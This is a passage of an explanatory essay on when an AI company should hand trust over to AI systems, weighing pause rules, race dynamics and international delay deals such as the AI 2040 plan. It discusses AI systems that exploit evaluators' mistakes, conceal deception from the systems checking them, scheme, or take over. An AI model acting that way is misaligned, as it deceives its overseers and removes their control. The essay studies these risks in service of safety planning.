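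Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, objects that developers can train a system to solve problems whose answers they can check, but can't reliably tell good advice about AI safety from bad. If they reward advice that seems good to them, they may train the system to exploit their mistakes. In response, Clymer proposes moving in small steps, so that each system only has to make a slightly more capable one and check it for deception. This would help if each system corrected more errors than it introduced, which Greenblatt's basin also requires.

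A draft roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's later scenario, AI 2040, gives a company a default rule for when to pause and when to hand over:

1. Keep improving the systems until they would be capable enough to take over if they were also trustworthy.
2. Then stop increasing their general capability, and use most of the remaining lead time to make them trustworthy and better at safety work.
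3. Hand over while there is still some lead time left.

The company pauses late because more capable systems can do more of the safety research. It should pause earlier if it has a large lead, and may need to if it can't control the systems that long. The rule partly corrects a bias Greenblatt expects companies to have. They may keep increasing capability and put off the handoff because handing over sounds more frightening than building a more powerful system.

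Greenblatt co-wrote the roadmap with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project as advice for a company that has only months. They say that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, and they expect real companies to behave less reasonably than it recommends.

### Objections to an early handoff

A rule about when to hand over needs a recognisable threshold. One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* objected that the definition of a trust handoff is too vague to provide one. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet it would be strange to say that the shareholders had handed trust to them. With a definition this vague, a leader could promise never to hand over trust and then claim to have kept the promise whatever happened. The same reader suggested asking how much oversight there is and whether power lies with one AI system or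 many competing ones. A company could make these questions more precise by asking whether its systems can change their own training without human approval, and how many separately developed systems would have to cooperate to seize its computers.

The argument for handing over early also assumes that handing over to scheming systems after one month is no worse than doing so after six. But in those five months, a government might stop the race or the rival might fail, and the company might no longer need a handoff. If such an event has a 5% chance each month, the chance that it happens within five months is about 23%. Suppose a handoff today has a 60% chance of success, and such an event would raise the chance to 90%. Waiting is then better unless the delay would cut the handoff's own chance of success below about 51%.

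In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Greenblatt wrote that handing over trust may well be a good idea even when there is a serious chance that the systems are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. A co-author of the draft replied that they didn't disagree much, but warned against treating it as reasonable to trust untrustworthy systems just because companies probably will. Greenblatt's point could be true for each company and still lead to a result that none of them wants. Suppose two companies each think that an early handoff has a 40% chance of disaster if they do it themselves and 60% if the other does it. Each then has a reason to go first, even if both could reduce the chance to 10% by waiting together. Each company's preparations also add to the emergency that the other uses to justify its own preparations.

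The leaders may also be relying on their AI systems to estimate how much lead time is left. They should get a separate estimate from people or systems that would gain nothing from a handoff, as they should when any adviser says there is no time.

### Buying time instead

With more lead time, the company could work more slowly and check more of what its systems did. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) links the available lead time to the amount of political support for safety. The last column of the table multiplies each period by ten, the assumed gain when people still check the work.

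| Source of the lead time | Lead time | Equivalent human work, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Strong international cooperation | 10 years | 100 years |
| The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10 to 30 years |
| A leading company | 2 to 9 months | 1.7 to 7.5 years |

If the work would take people 25 to 125 years, ten years would be enough for most of that range without an unchecked handoff to AI systems. One to three years would be enough only for the lowest estimates, and a company's own lead would be much too short.

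In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* called for delaying superintelligence by ten years. In its scenario, which the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the plan and a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence poses.

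Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms-control deal. Under it, each country could take the time to become confident its systems were safe, without worrying that the other would cut corners and race ahead. Such a deal addresses the problem of the two companies that each have a reason to go first.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal that would ban rapid progress driven by automated AI research. Companies would publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced systems, and several companies in different countries would reach similar levels of capability. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy computing power that the other had added since the deal began, for example with a remote switch. This would reduce the incentive to sign the deal, build more data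 centres and then race.

A deal would work only if each side could detect cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States and China have enough influence over the makers of advanced chips to restrict sales to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and by the plan's estimate, inspectors could find 98.5% of all chips. If there were 20 million such chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000, which could be enough for a serious secret project if someone brought them together.

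Some readers of the plan doubt that controlling computers would be sufficient. If researchers discover a much more efficient way to train AI systems, a few hidden chips might be enough to do this. The plan includes measures to slow such discoveries, but one reader would also restrict what researchers may publish. One of the plan's authors replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Other readers would prefer a pause of more than 25 years, or would mainly limit the supply of chips, which one reader thinks could gain 15 to 30 years.

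These proposals give some reason to think that governments could enforce a delay if they wanted one. They are much weaker evidence that governments will want one, or that a deal would last ten years. A company with six months therefore can't assume that a deal will arrive in time.

Redwood Research notes that deferring to AI earlier could also save people who would otherwise die of old age or illness. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of these deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 300 million more deaths, or just under 4% of the world's population. If only people alive today count, the delay would be worth it as long as it reduced the risk of everyone dying by more than about 4 percentage points. If future generations also count, a much smaller reduction would justify the delay.

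A company can't sign a treaty, but it could stop increasing its systems' capability and give its safety research to whoever overtakes it. The roadmap says this might look like the right choice in hindsight, but predicts that chief executives will strongly resist it.

The company could also have its AI systems help governments gain time, for example by designing ways for countries to inspect each other's data centres. People could test a design by trying to cheat it, so the company would get useful work from its systems without having to defer to them on strategy.
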